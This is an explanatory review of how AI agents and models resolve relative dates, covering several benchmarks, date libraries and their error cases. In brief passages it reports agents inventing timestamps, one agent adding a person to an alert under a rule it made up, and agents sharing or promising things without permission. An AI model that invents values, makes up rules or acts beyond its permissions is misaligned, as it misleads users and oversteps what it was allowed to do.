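Llama has no valid score in the first column because the version tested was not trained to follow instructions and mostly repeated the question.

The five open models date from 2024, had no tools, and were limited to 128 tokens per answer, which left little room for intermediate steps. The results are therefore more useful for showing which rules cause errors than for estimating a current agent's error rate.

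The examples in the second column help to explain the failures. Each gave a question of the same type and its correct answer without any working, so a model could learn from it what kind of answer to give but not how to calculate it. Even so, eight examples raised Qwen's score from 10.2% to 51.8%.

Part of that gain came from better formatting. Without examples, 29.4% of Qwen's answers were in a valid form, and about a third of those were correct. With eight examples, 93.8% were valid. If the same share of these had been correct, Qwen would have scored about 33%. The remaining 19 points must come from something else, probably more accurate interpretation of the questions.

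Some of those expectations are hard to guess. In the generated questions, the correct answer to "next Monday" is a timestamp at 9 am. If the question doesn't state that hour, a model could find the right Monday and still be marked wrong for writing midnight. The answer key also assumes one reading of "next Monday", though English speakers disagree about what it means. Still, almost half of Qwen's answers were wrong even with eight examples, and unfamiliar conventions probably don't explain all of those errors.

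GPT-5-nano's lower score with eight examples than with none is probably misleading, because the test run produced answers to only 412 of the 500 questions and the researchers counted the missing ones as wrong. GPT-5-nano got about 82% of the questions it answered right, and Gemini, with the same gap in its answers, got about 77%. The unanswered questions may have been harder than average, so these figures could be somewhat too high.

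### Why more training helped so little

After training on the generated questions, four open models scored between 74.6% and 86.6% on new questions from the same generator. The three with valid results on both sets scored 36.6% to 45.2% on the naturalistic questions. Llama had the largest drop, from 86.6% to 39.6%.

The naturalistic questions are not inherently much harder than the generated ones. Without examples or extra training, GPT-5-nano scored 76.9% on a sample of the generated questions and 73.2% on the naturalistic ones, while Gemini scored 57.3% and 57.8%. The fine-tuned models seem to have learned the generator's patterns more than the rules of civil time. Phi-4, Qwen and Llama did better on the naturalistic questions with eight examples in the prompt than after training on more than 60,000.

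Differences between the two sets explain some of the drop. In the generated questions about ISO weeks, the answer is a week label such as 2026-W50, while in the 25 naturalistic questions on the same topic, it is a date. A model that had learned to answer with week labels would get those 25 wrong, which could lower its score by up to five percentage points. Mistral also left 68 of the 500 questions unanswered.

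A more serious problem is that 964 of the 1,134 generated questions about ambiguous times have an answer key that lists the same instant twice. The scorer treats this as a single time, so these questions can't test whether a model can handle a repeated hour. With instructions about the answer format but no examples, Mistral scored 69.0% on the ambiguous-time questions and 16.2% overall. The 69.0% is weak evidence that it can handle the clocks going back.

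The other question types are more informative. With the same instructions, Gemma got 55.0% of the skipped-hour questions right, but Gemma, Mistral and Qwen all scored at most 1.9% on date line questions and at most 3.0% on business-day questions. *When 1+1 ≠ 2* also lists mistakes with time zone offsets such as Kathmandu's, choosing the wrong occurrence of a repeated hour, and assigning dates near the start of the year to the wrong week. For example, 1 January 2021 belongs to the last ISO week of 2020.

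Among the answers that the scorer could compare with the key, the median error was 30 minutes for the fine-tuned Mistral and 10 minutes for Phi-4. Errors of this size are much smaller than the misses of over 100 days in *PRIMETIME*, and a user might not notice one until they were late for a call.

Some of the generated questions involve adding business days or finding a date such as "two Fridays from now", but the longest period listed in hours or minutes is four hours, so they can't test whether models distinguish "24 hours later" from "same time tomorrow". That difference is more likely than a repeated hour in the middle of the night to affect an ordinary reminder.

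### An agent that put two dates in the wrong order

Even a comparison between two dates can go wrong during a longer task. *OfficePrism* (Liu, Luo and colleagues, 2027) tested agents on 420 Chinese-language office requests in a simulated company. In one, the user asked an agent to check the contracts of three employees involved in a fraud investigation. If any contract expired before 31 December 2025, the agent had to file a high-priority alert with the names and expiry dates.

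The agent, Claude Code running the model Kimi K3, retrieved the right employees' records. One employee's contract expired on 14 August 2025, the second's expired on 29 October 2025, and the third had no active contract. The agent then treated 29 October 2025 as later than 31 December 2025 and left the second employee out of the alert. It also included the third employee, under a rule it had made up.

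The agent had both dates in ISO 8601 format. Dates in that format sort chronologically even as plain text, so a program could have compared them correctly. The alert contained a well-written list with no sign that a name was missing.

Liu and colleagues chose this case as an illustration, so it doesn't show how often such mistakes happen. Kimi K3 completed the same task correctly with a different agent program, so it can evidently put these two dates in order, but it didn't do so every time an agent needed it to.

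## What agent benchmarks measure and report

A single run, such as the one in which Kimi K3 put two dates in the wrong order, can show how an agent gets a date wrong but not how often. Benchmarks give agents hundreds of tasks and count how many they complete, and several include requests for a reminder "tomorrow" or a meeting "next Friday". But most give one score for the whole task, which doesn't separate date errors from other failures.

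### ToolSandbox

ToolSandbox, a test environment that Lu and colleagues built at Apple in 2024, has 34 tools and 1,032 scenarios. A language model plays the user, so the agent can ask questions before it acts. In 472 of the scenarios, the agent has to convert something the user says into the form a tool accepts, a step the researchers call canonicalization. This includes converting "this Friday" to 5/24/2024, but also converting a dollar sign to the currency code USD and finding the Golden Gate Bridge's latitude and longitude.

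Some tasks combine these skills. Lu and colleagues started with simple requests, such as a reminder to buy chocolate milk at a given Unix timestamp and coordinates, then made them harder. One harder version asks for the reminder "tomorrow 5PM at Whole Foods on McKinley Ave", so the agent can get the day or the shop wrong. In one conversation, GPT-4o made a canonicalization error unrelated to time when it found several possible locations and used the first without asking the user.

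The table gives average scores out of 100. The last column covers 224 scenarios in which the agent lacked a tool it needed, in some cases the clock.

| Model | Canonicalization | Missing tool |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 76.6 | 42.0 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 71.1 | 57.3 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 70.4 | 22.3 |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 65.5 | 44.2 |
| GPT-4 | 65.2 | 33.6 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 51.6 | 76.2 |
| Mistral 7B | 6.1 | 76.8 |

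Each scenario's score is the average of how closely the run matched each milestone, such as reading the clock and saving the right reminder, so these scores are not percentages of completed tasks. If those were the only two milestones, an agent that read the clock but saved the reminder for the wrong day would still score at least 50.

GPT-4 scored lower than the weaker GPT-3.5 Turbo, and dates are probably not the whole reason. GPT-4 tended to send several calls at once even when one depended on another, and ToolSandbox makes such calls fail. A scenario could involve both a relative date and a dependency, such as having to switch on Wi-Fi before searching for a shop. The 472 scenarios are also probably only 59 distinct ones, since the number in every category is a multiple of eight and the researchers tested eight versions of the toolset.

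Lu and colleagues single out time as especially difficult. They report that models frequently made up timestamps and converted relative dates wrongly, but they don't give a count. Two of their examples are the GPT-4 failures described earlier, the wrong shift for "next Friday 5PM" and the invented current time. In a third, GPT-4o made up a time when it could have worked from the current timestamp. The first is an arithmetic error and the other two are anchor errors. Every agent had instructions not to make assumptions about the values in a tool call.

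An agent that invents the current time when it has no clock gets zero for that scenario. GPT-4's average of 33.6 in the missing-tool category suggests that it often went ahead when it should have stopped. But a high score can reflect a failure to call tools rather than caution. Mistral 7B had the highest score in the table because it often called no tools, and in those cases it couldn't send one an invented timestamp.

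All of these models are now obsolete, so ToolSandbox is useful mainly for its examples of what can go wrong.

### WorkBench in 2024

*WorkBench* (Styles, Miller and colleagues, 2024) tests agents on requests that an office worker might send to an assistant. Its simulated company has a calendar with 300 events, an inbox with 500 emails, and databases of customers, projects and website visits. The agent has 26 tools for reading and changing this data. There are 690 tasks, ten from each of 69 templates, and many depend on the date. In one, the agent must cancel the user's meetings "on Friday before 10:30". In another, it must schedule a catch-up in the first free slot "from tomorrow" if the user hasn't met Carlos "in the last 7 days".

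WorkBench's prompt gives the date as Thursday 30 November 2023 and the time as midnight, so the agent doesn't need to call a clock or work out the weekday. The calendar tools take a date and clock time without a UTC offset. WorkBench therefore can't reveal errors caused by a stale system prompt, a server in another time zone or a wrong offset. It tests whether an agent that has the correct current date and time can choose the right reading of a relative time expression and calculate the date.

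When the agent finishes, a program compares the databases with the correct final state. The agent can reach that state by any route, including making a mistake and fixing it. If it leaves any change that doesn't match the correct state, the run counts as having a harmful side effect. Booking a meeting for the wrong day would be a side effect, while searching the wrong day, finding nothing and giving up would be an ordinary failure.

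GPT-4 was the best of the five models. It completed 43% of the tasks and caused side effects in 26%. Styles and colleagues describe three kinds of failure that involve dates, without counting them:

- In the 120 tasks about website statistics, where 54% of runs had side effects, GPT-4 often plotted the wrong period.
- When a user wanted to cancel their next meeting with Sam, the agent could fail by searching for past events.
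- When a user asked on Monday 20 November to cancel all meetings on Tuesday, GPT-4 searched 28 November, found nothing and left the meetings in place.

In the last example, GPT-4's choice of 28 November could come from either of two errors, and the final state of the calendar doesn't show which. If the date was 20 November, GPT-4 skipped Tuesday the 21st and chose the Tuesday after, which is an odd reading of plain "Tuesday". But the benchmark's prompt gives the date as 30 November. If GPT-4 was working from that date, it chose the Tuesday just past instead of the next one, as it could with Sam's meeting.

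Comparing final states also misses date errors that don't change the outcome. In 122 of the tasks, the correct outcome is no change. For example, the user may want a meeting with Akira only if they haven't met in the last seven days, but they have. An agent that searched the wrong dates would still pass if it found another meeting with Akira on those dates. An agent that did nothing would also pass. Mixtral, one of the weaker models, completed 77% of the tasks that needed no action and 2% of the rest.

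### WorkBench in 2026

*WorkBench Revisited* (Styles and Miller, 2026) tested 24 models in June 2026 on a corrected version of the benchmark. It gives the best available view of how agents have changed, because the tasks are mostly the same as in 2024. The table shows selected results as percentages of the 690 tasks.

| Model | Completed | Harmful side effects |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 97.7 | 1.9 |
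| Claude Opus 4.8 | 96.2 | 2.5 |
| GPT-5.5 | 94.9 | 3.9 |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 88.0 | 6.8 |
| GPT-5 | 84.3 | 13.0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 74.8 | 16.7 |
| GPT-4o | 69.0 | 15.1 |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 48.6 | 28.6 |
| Mistral Small 4 | 38.3 | 44.3 |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 31.3 | 38.7 |

Part of the rise from 43% to 97.7% comes from changes to the test. In 2024, models had to write tool calls in a specific text format, and GPT-4's most common error was getting that format wrong. Giving it extra attempts after these errors raised its score to 49%. When Styles and Miller rescored GPT-4 on the corrected tasks, again with extra attempts, it reached 57%. The fairer comparison is therefore between 57% and 97.7%, which is still a very large improvement.

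Some of GPT-4's charts "for the wrong period" may have been correct. The website data ended on 29 November, and the original answer key required each chart to end on that date. A model that plotted up to the current date, 30 November, drew the same chart but failed because the saved file's name included the end date. Styles and Miller found 56 tasks with this problem and now accept either date. In 2024, GPT-4 had side effects in about 65 of the 120 website tasks, so the faulty key could explain a good part of them. The paper doesn't report how many of GPT-4's charts the faulty key affected.

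The researchers also revisited the six largest sources of error from 2024. None is specifically about dates, but several could include date errors. Leading models no longer update the wrong event or fail to find a free calendar slot. They still sometimes misuse search, mainly because many of the search tools return at most five results and the models treat those as the complete results.

Claude Fable 5 failed 16 of the 690 tasks, so date errors caused failures in at most 2.3% of tasks. The rate could be higher among tasks with a relative time expression, since not every task has one. Still, this is good evidence that a leading model can handle ordinary office time expressions when the prompt supplies the date and weekday.

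The evidence has two main limits. The tasks and their answers have been public since 2024, so newer models may have seen them in training, and Styles and Miller have no private tasks to check this with. The prompt also gives the same current date for every task, Thursday 30 November, and a model that does well with that date could do less well on a Sunday or in the last week of December.

In Styles and Miller's results, the best model, Fable 5, failed only 16 tasks, but about 13 of those failures had harmful side effects. These figures don't support their conclusion that the strongest agents now fail almost entirely in harmless ways. Cheaper models are far less dependable. Mistral Small 4, a current model, caused side effects more often than the older GPT-3.5-turbo, so a developer who picks a small model to save money can't assume that the leading models' results apply to it.

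In one of the remaining failures, a user suspected that a colleague, Dmitri, had overdue tasks and wanted a meeting with him if so. Two of Dmitri's unfinished tasks were due that day, 30 November. The day had only just begun at midnight, so they weren't overdue yet, but the model booked the meeting anyway. It may have interpreted "overdue" loosely enough to include tasks due that day, which would be an interpretation error. Or it may have correctly identified the tasks as not overdue but acted as if they were, which would be an application error.

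Another failed task shows how context can settle an ambiguous phrase. The user wants a project task "due next Friday" and a meeting "tomorrow" if website engagement has grown enough since Friday. Claude Opus 4.8 compared a percentage with a raw number and wrongly took no action, so it never needed a date for "next Friday". From Thursday 30 November, the nearest Friday is 1 December, but the user has already called that day "tomorrow". "Next Friday" must therefore mean 8 December, and an agent that always chose the nearest Friday would get it wrong.

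### Weekdays in group chats

In WorkBench, the agent acts on a user's request. *PROEVENT* (Li, Pan and Wang, 2026) tests agents on a harder task, which is to read a user's chats and keep the user's timetable up to date without being asked. The agent can insert, update or delete events. The benchmark's 1,249 synthetic chats include irrelevant messages, failed plans and several conversations at once.

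On this test, GPT-5.1 got 57.3% of events right and produced an entirely correct timetable in 26.7% of cases, compared with 94.4% and 90.5% for people. An event counts as correct only if the time, place, participants and other details all match, so these scores don't measure date errors alone. Many failures had other causes, such as adding events when none were needed or missing ones that the speakers only implied.

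Li and colleagues compared the types of error made by GPT-5.1 and Qwen3-32B, an open model. Qwen3-32B converted weekdays to the wrong dates, and they found no such errors from GPT-5.1. In their example, set on 15 December 2025, someone suggests a fitness class on Thursday at the same time as the previous session. Qwen3-32B looked up that session and correctly chose 16:00, but it put the class on 19 December, a Friday. The example gives the date without the weekday, so the model first had to work out that the 15th was a Monday.

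The paper's text gives no count of these errors. The comparison suggests that stronger models handle weekday conversion better than weaker ones, which fits the WorkBench results. However, neither model in the comparison is among the leaders of late 2026.

Models also struggled when a chat fixed the date but not the time. For a book club "this Friday" with no time yet, the instructions were to save only the date, but GPT-5.1 saved nothing. A benchmark that accepted only complete timestamps would encourage the opposite mistake of inventing a time.

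### Date errors inside a larger category

In *Agent-Diff*, Pysklo, Zhuravel and Watson (2026) built copies of four office services, including Google Calendar, and had nine models attempt 224 tasks by writing code. As in WorkBench, a program checks what changed. An agent fails a task if it makes any change the task doesn't call for.

The calendar tasks contain many relative time expressions, some of them ambiguous. In one task, the agent must create an event for a party to watch a meteor shower "this Saturday at midnight" and schedule a telescope setup session for Saturday evening. The setup has to come before the party, so "midnight" must mean the end of Saturday. An agent that wrote 00:00 on Saturday would schedule the party 24 hours early.

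The benchmark does have a category for date errors, called "time orientation error", which covers confusing past and future, miscalculating dates or times, and confusing time zones. It is one of 31 kinds of error that Pysklo and colleagues had a language model, Gemini 3 Flash, look for in records of the agents' work. They then merged it with 15 other kinds of reasoning error, such as forgetting an earlier action or misreading the word "except". At least one error from this merged category appeared in 53.6% of the 3,955 runs they analysed, so the share of runs with date errors could be anywhere from almost none to about half.

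Even a separate count of time orientation errors would miss some wrong dates. The judge is instructed to classify an invented timestamp as a hallucinated parameter, and it could classify a date that is one day out as an off-by-one error, which is a category under quantitative reasoning. The count could also include wrong dates that never reached the calendar, because the judge can record errors that the agent later corrected.

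Comparing scores across the four services doesn't show much about how well agents resolve time expressions either. Gemini 3 Flash scored 62.2 on the calendar tasks and 80.3 on those for Box, a file storage service, and Pysklo and colleagues suggest that reasoning about time may partly explain the gap. But the average across all nine models was higher for the calendar (68.5) than for Box (64.2). The calendar tasks also tended to need more steps and change more items. In the two failed calendar runs the paper describes in detail, one agent did not delete a calendar as required and the other ran out of steps.

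### A clock that moves

Most benchmarks keep the time fixed while the agent works. *CoworkerBench* (Barres, Mekala and colleagues, 2026) instead simulates a working day in which agents deal with colleagues, played by language models, through email, chat and calendar. Each of the agent's turns takes 30 simulated seconds, so a time that the agent read at the start is 20 minutes old after 40 turns. If a colleague then asked for a call "in half an hour" and the agent counted from the old time, it would schedule the call 20 minutes too early. WorkBench can't detect this error because its clock stays at midnight.

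The benchmark has 566 checks across 100 tasks. Some are technical, meaning that the agent can pass them by itself with the information it has, and others depend on its relationship to other people. The eleven models passed 92.8% of the technical checks and 69.7% of the others. Working out a date would usually be technical, but the headline figures don't separate it from other technical work. Barres and colleagues deliberately kept the technical side of the tasks easy, so agents would probably do worse on dates that are hard to work out.

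CoworkerBench also shows how much an agent's results vary between runs. The best agent completed 68.2% of tasks on a single attempt. Over three attempts, it completed 84.0% at least once but only 50.0% every time. If every attempt had the same independent chance of success, the agent would complete about 32% of tasks all three times (0.682³), so the failures cluster in certain tasks. Many of these failures came from promising or sharing things without permission, not from mistakes about dates. But consistency also matters for reminders, because a user who asks for one gets a single attempt. A benchmark that ran each request once could miss that an agent which usually chooses the right Friday occasionally chooses the wrong one.

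### What counts as the right date

When a user gives a relative time, ACEBench expects the tool call to contain an absolute timestamp, while HammerBench expects the user's original phrase. For "remind me next Friday at 5 pm", the correct argument would contain a date such as 2026-12-11 in ACEBench and "next Friday" in HammerBench, so an argument that is correct for one benchmark would be wrong for the other.

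A benchmark can reasonably expect the original phrase in the tool call if the tool can interpret it. But a model can then pass the test by copying the words, so the test can't detect an anchor error, an interpretation error or an arithmetic error. A test that expects a timestamp can detect all three but doesn't distinguish between them, and it requires a single correct reading of a phrase that may have two.

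Because of this conflict, UniToolCall leaves out tools with time arguments. This makes the remaining scores easier to compare, but a model could do well without ever handling a date.

Even a simple phrase can cause trouble for an answer key. WorkBench has tasks that depend on what happened in "the last N days". Styles and Miller found that the original key subtracted N from today's date, and they changed it to subtract one day less. For the last 7 days, counted from 30 November, the two versions start on different dates:

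```
original key:   30 − 7      =  23 November
corrected key:  30 − 7 + 1  =  24 November
```

The new key covers seven calendar dates, counting today. But the prompt sets the time at midnight, as 30 November begins. Seven full days before that is the start of 23 November, which matches the original key. Both readings are reasonable, and an agent could fail under either key by choosing the other reading. The change affected only a handful of tasks, so it hardly alters the overall scores. It would matter much more in a benchmark made up entirely of such phrases.

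Styles and Miller also corrected a task that asked the agent to push a meeting back by two hours. The meeting would then have ended at 18:30, although the prompt said that no meeting could end after 18:00. Before the correction, a model that correctly refused was scored as failing.

LongMemEval, a test of long-term memory in chat assistants, avoids some of these disputes by instructing its judge, a language model, to accept a count of days that is off by one. That is fair for a question such as "how many days ago did I buy the bike?", because people disagree about whether to count the first day. It would be a poor rule for bookings, because it would hide one of the most likely anchor errors, in which an agent takes the date from a UTC server in the evening and is off by exactly one day.

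### No separate score for relative dates

The main results of these benchmarks don't include how often current leading models turn a relative time expression into the right tool argument. WorkBench comes closest, because Fable 5 failed so few of its tasks that date errors must have been rare. CivilTime-Bench includes 50 questions about relative days, but it asks for written answers, and its published results are for small models. The study by Su, Wang and colleagues found that models treated past appointments as upcoming, but it measured advice rather than tool calls.

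A developer could measure this directly with pairs of requests that differ only in how they give the time, such as a reminder for "next Friday at 5 pm" and the same reminder for "11 December 2026 at 5 pm". If an agent did worse on the first, the relative expression would be the likely cause. Lu and colleagues came close to this design in 2024, when they wrote scenarios with exact timestamps and then replaced the timestamps with phrases such as "tomorrow 5PM". But the harder version of the chocolate milk reminder also changed the location, and the published scores don't compare the two versions.

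The test would also need to run each request at several times of day. An agent that counts from the UTC date gets the date wrong only when the local date differs, so a benchmark with one fixed time could miss that error no matter how many tasks it had.

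## Letting the model interpret and a program compute

An agent can leave date arithmetic to ordinary software. The model decides what a phrase means and writes that meaning as a short piece of code, which the software runs to calculate the date. This should prevent most arithmetic errors, because a date library adds 250 days as reliably as it adds two. But the date will still be wrong if the model misinterprets the phrase or starts from the wrong day.

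### Phrases as expressions

A TIMEX3 tag holds a single value, and no single calendar unit covers "the past three summers". In *A Semantically Compositional Annotation Scheme for Time Normalization* (2016), Bethard and Parker proposed a scheme called SCATE, which builds the meaning of a phrase from smaller parts:

- An interval is a stretch of the timeline. It includes its start but not its end, so Wednesday 9 December 2026 runs from 00:00 on the 9th up to 00:00 on the 10th.
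- A period is a length of time, such as two weeks, with no fixed place on the calendar.
- A repeating interval is a set of intervals that recur, such as all Fridays or all summers.
- An operator combines these into a new time. SCATE has 18 operators, including Next, Last and After.

Each operator has an exact definition. Given an anchor that runs from t₁ to t₂ and a repeating interval such as "Friday", Next returns the earliest Friday that starts at or after t₂, and Last returns the latest Friday that ends at or before t₁.

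The Python library normit offers these operators as code. Here are three phrases written for the user in Los Angeles, with the results that follow from the definitions:

```
today  = Interval.of(2026, 12, 9)          # a Wednesday
friday = Repeating(DAY, WEEK, value=4)     # Monday is 0

"next Friday"
Next(today, friday)
    -> 11 December 2026

"the Friday of next week"
Nth(Next(today, Repeating(WEEK)), friday, index=1)
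    -> 18 December 2026

"the past three summers"
LastN(today, Summer(), n=3)
    -> June to August of 2026, 2025 and 2024
```

In the first expression, the anchor ends at 00:00 on Thursday the 10th, and the first Friday to start after that is the 11th. The second finds next week, the 14th to the 20th, and takes its first Friday. The third steps back one summer at a time and returns three separate intervals, which a TIMEX3 value can't hold.

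The agent would still have to add the clock time and the UTC offset for the reminder. The times in normit's published examples have no offset, so the agent could still encode the time incorrectly even if the calculation is correct.

### The operator carries the ambiguity

A user who says "next Friday" and means the 18th needs the second expression. Both expressions are exact and run without error, so running the program doesn't reveal that the model has chosen the wrong one. The operator's name may even encourage a mistake, since a model that sees "next" could easily write Next every time and always get the nearest Friday. Unlike a bare date, though, the code shows which reading the model chose, so a developer can check it or replace it with a rule.

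"In two weeks" is a similar case. With a period, After moves the whole anchor forward, while Next returns the stretch of time that follows the anchor:

```
After(today, Period(WEEK, 2))   -> 23 December
Next(today, Period(WEEK, 2))    -> 10 to 23 December
```

The first gives the date for a call to the dentist, and the second gives the time available to finish a report.

People trained in the scheme also disagree about such choices. Bethard and Parker had two students annotate five news articles independently. The students' agreement (F1) was 0.917 on which words to mark and how to classify them, but 0.821 when the links between the parts also had to match. In about a quarter of the disagreements, they had marked the same words but linked them differently. For example, one article quoted a diplomat on "the incidents of Aug. 7". One student counted back from the date of the article and the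 other from the moment the diplomat spoke. The second reading is correct because the speech could be much older than the article.

### Models that write SCATE code

In *A Semantic Parsing Framework for End-to-End Time Normalization*, Su, Yu and colleagues (2025) tested whether language models could write these expressions. They turned SCATE into a Python library and gave each model a long manual for it, a news text and the text's date. The model had to find every time expression and write code for it. They then ran the code and gave credit for an expression only if the model had found it and the resulting interval exactly matched the human annotation.

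The human-annotated data came from TempEval-3, with 557 expressions for training and 313 for testing. On the training set, six large models averaged 62% accuracy, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet did best with 69%. These scores are probably inflated, because the researchers also used the training set to refine the manual. On the test set, Claude's accuracy fell to 49%.

The researchers wanted a model small enough to run cheaply, so they had Claude annotate 10,000 sentences from news sites. After discarding examples whose code failed to run, they trained a half-billion-parameter version of Qwen 2.5 on the remaining 8,583.

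| Method | Accuracy on the test set (%) |
|---|---|
| Small Qwen, trained on Claude's examples and the human ones | 59 |
| GPT-4.1, writing code | 51 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, writing code | 49 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, writing dates directly | 38 |
| Small Qwen, trained on Claude's examples only | 37 |
| Small Qwen, trained on the human examples only | 1 |

The small model beat Claude, which had written most of its training data, probably because it had learned the test set's annotation conventions rather than because it was better at interpreting time expressions. Adding 557 human examples from the same annotation project as the test set raised its accuracy from 37% to 59%. Those examples would have taught it conventions such as marking "weekend" instead of "over the weekend", which a model working from a manual could easily get wrong.

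Claude was 11 points more accurate when it wrote code than when it wrote dates directly. This supports the division of labour, but some of the gain may come from fuller instructions. For the code, Claude had a manual with pages of advice on which words to mark and how to interpret them, while for the dates it had only a few examples.

Su, Yu and colleagues examined 20 of the small model's errors. In 14, the model missed a time expression. In two it marked the wrong boundaries, and in two it left out part of a nested comparison. Only one error was a wrong operator (Next instead of After for "later"), and in another the model reduced "11/02/89" to the year 1989. If these 20 are typical, the model was right about roughly four-fifths of the expressions it found. An agent setting a reminder would have less trouble finding the phrase, since a request is usually one sentence, but it would meet more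 phrases like "next Friday", where choosing the operator is the hard part.

Discarding code that doesn't run can't remove code that runs but misinterprets the time expression. The manual also contains an inconsistency. Its rule is that "last" with a month refers to the current year if that month is already over. By that rule, "last February" on 1 March 1998 means February 1998, but the manual's example gives February 1997. Claude may have passed this inconsistency on to the small model.

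### Converting between calendars

Handing the calculation to a program produces the largest gain on a task that models do very badly unaided. In *SPAN*, Miao, Fu and Wei (2025) asked models to convert dates between the Gregorian calendar and the Chinese lunar, Islamic, Hebrew, Persian and Shaka calendars. A typical question gives today's date in one calendar and asks for the date some days later in the other. The shifts were small, from one to ten days or weeks, or one to five years for questions about festivals. The 37,380 questions were set on 21 dates between 1960 and 2060.

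The six models (GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Pro, DeepSeek-V3, Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen 2.5 72B) averaged 34.5%, and none exceeded 80% on any of the 21 dates. They did worse with future dates than past ones, and worse when converting to the Gregorian calendar than from it. The 34.5% average may overstate their ability, because some of the questions ask only for a yes or no, and the correct answer is always yes. A model that always answered yes would get full marks on those questions, not the 50% that Miao and colleagues assume.

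They then built Time Agent from GPT-4o and a conversion tool. GPT-4o reads the question and writes Python code that calls the tool, an interpreter runs the code, and GPT-4o uses the result to answer. Time Agent averaged 95.31%, compared with 59.29% for OpenAI's o1, a model trained to reason at length before answering, without the tool, and 43.69% for GPT-4o with web search.

The comparison mainly shows the value of having the right tool. Time Agent could look up the equivalent date, while o1 had to work it out from the rules of each calendar. The same tool also produced the answer key, so the agent would be marked correct even if the tool converted a date wrongly. Most of the failures that did show up were code that wouldn't run or had small logical mistakes.

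Few everyday requests are this difficult. "Remind me in ten days" needs no conversion between calendars, so the 34.5% figure doesn't show how often a model would get it wrong. But some ordinary requests do depend on another calendar. To set a reminder for "the day before Chinese New Year", an agent needs the festival's date, which changes each year and is 6 February in 2027. A program should look this up. For Islamic festivals, even the program may be a day out, because some countries start the month when the new moon is sighted, and a library can only predict the sighting.

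### Follow-up dates in doctors' notes

In *Reliable Extraction of Clinical Follow-Up Instructions* (2026), Laufer, Aperstein and Apartsin apply the same division of labour to instructions such as "MRI brain in two weeks". Their system doesn't use a large language model. It has four steps:

1. BioBERT, a small neural network trained on medical text, marks each medical action and each time phrase in the note.
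2. A second component links each action to its time phrase, or to none.
3. A lookup table converts the action to one of 28 standard names.
4. Fixed rules convert the time phrase to a number of days from the visit. If no rule fits, a date library called dateparser tries the phrase, counting from the visit date and preferring future dates.

The researchers tested it on synthetic notes written by GPT-4o-mini, which included distractions such as the dates of old symptoms. They compared it with GPT-4o-mini itself and with a version of Llama 3 8B trained on the same notes, both of which wrote the actions and dates directly. There were two test sets of 259 notes each, one with kinds of action that had appeared in training and the other with new kinds. The figures are F1 scores as percentages, except in the last column.

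| System | Action, familiar kinds | Action and date, familiar kinds | Action and date, new kinds | Average date error, familiar kinds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BioBERT and rules | 99.7 | 99.7 | 98.6 | 0 days |
| Llama 3 8B, trained | 99.2 | 51.0 | 56.7 | 21 days |
| GPT-4o-mini | 96.3 | 52.8 | 53.2 | 24 days |

The two language models almost always named the right action, but they got only about half of the action-date pairs right. Part of the gap comes from the way the test defines a month. The rules and the answer key both count every month as 30 days, so for a visit on 9 December 2026, "in two months" means 7 February. A model that answered 9 February, as most people would, would be marked wrong.

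In one published error, GPT-4o-mini resolved "in approximately two months" to a date 304 days in the past, when the key was 60 days ahead. Since 61 − 365 = −304, the model seems to have counted two calendar months correctly and then written the wrong year. Even with the right year, the answer would have failed by a day. Laufer and colleagues don't report how many errors were only a day or two, so the true size of the gap is unclear. But the average error was three weeks, so the models also made large mistakes, as when Llama read "ten mos" (ten months) as 182 days.

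The baselines were small models without tools. The researchers acknowledge that a model with a calculator would recover most of the advantage.

They also argue that a wrong date from their system has a single cause that a person can find. The system keeps the phrase it marked, the link it made and the number of days it computed, so an auditor can see which of them is wrong. A model that writes only "2025-06-13" leaves nothing to inspect. Keeping this record is useful, but the claim is slightly too strong. A date can be wrong for two reasons at once, and an audit that checked the output against the rules would miss a bad rule, such as the 30-day month. The system also counts everything from the visit, so it would probably give the wrong date for "MRI six weeks after surgery" unless the surgery was on the day of the visit.

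Real notes are a harder test. The researchers found 48 follow-up instructions in 20 transcribed notes, but only 19 fitted the system's list of actions. Another 13% of the instructions recommended a listed action without giving a time.

*SAG-Mem-1.0 Technical Report* (2026) describes a similar use of rules in an agent's memory. When the agent retrieves an old message, a program adds the date after each relative expression it recognizes, calculated from the message's date. It leaves phrases it doesn't recognize for the model to interpret and doesn't change quoted text, where "yesterday" may be relative to a different day.

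### Code that runs and gives the wrong day

A library has to settle many details that a phrase leaves open, and a model that doesn't know the library's defaults can write code that looks right but is wrong. These examples follow from normit's definitions, with `today` and `friday` as before.

| Request | Code | Result | What the user probably means |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Friday at 5 pm", said on the morning of Friday 11 December | `Next(Interval.of(2026, 12, 11), friday)` | The 18th | The 11th |
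| "next Friday", with Friday numbered 5 as in ISO 8601 | `Next(today, Repeating(DAY, WEEK, value=5))` | Saturday the 12th | A Friday |
| "last night" | `Last(today, Night())` | 00:00 to 06:00 on Tuesday the 8th | Tuesday evening into Wednesday morning |
| "the past three summers", from a user in Sydney | `LastN(today, Summer(), n=3)` | June to August | December to February |

In the first row, Next excludes the current day unless the model adds `interval_included=True`. In the third row, the library defines night as midnight to 6 am, and Last must return a night that ended before Wednesday began, so it goes back one night too far. This mistake is plausible because the manual that Su, Yu and colleagues gave their models recommends this code for "last night".

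The manual also has an example in which "next week", counted from Friday 12 April 2024, begins on Tuesday the 16th. If the library really behaves this way, "the Monday of next week" would resolve to 21 December instead of the 14th for the user in Los Angeles. "The Friday of next week" would still be right, so a developer who tested only Fridays would miss the problem.

Ordinary tests can miss such differences. *DateSAT* (Cui, Tiwari and Padhye, 2026) examined two functions that ChatGPT had written to check whether an event falls within 18 months of a starting date. One counts the whole months between the dates, and the other adds 18 months to the start and checks whether the event comes before the result. The functions agreed on 10,000 random pairs of dates, but they disagree when the start is 31 March 2025 and the event is 30 September 2026. The first function counts only 17 whole months,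 so it places the event inside the window. The second uses a library that changes the non-existent 31 September to 30 September, so the event falls on the cutoff date, not before it, and is just outside the window. Both functions calculate correctly, but they use different definitions of 18 months, and the user never chose between them.

DateSAT, a solver that searches for dates satisfying a set of conditions, found this case in 0.023 seconds. Cui and colleagues also tried it on a question about US tax law. A company buys another company's shares in stages over up to 12 months, and then has until the middle of the ninth month after the acquisition to file for a certain tax treatment. The question was whether it can still file 500 days after its first purchase. Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6 Luna both answered no, because 500 days is longer than the filing period. The correct answer is yes, because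 the filing period starts with the acquisition, which may come almost a year after the first purchase.

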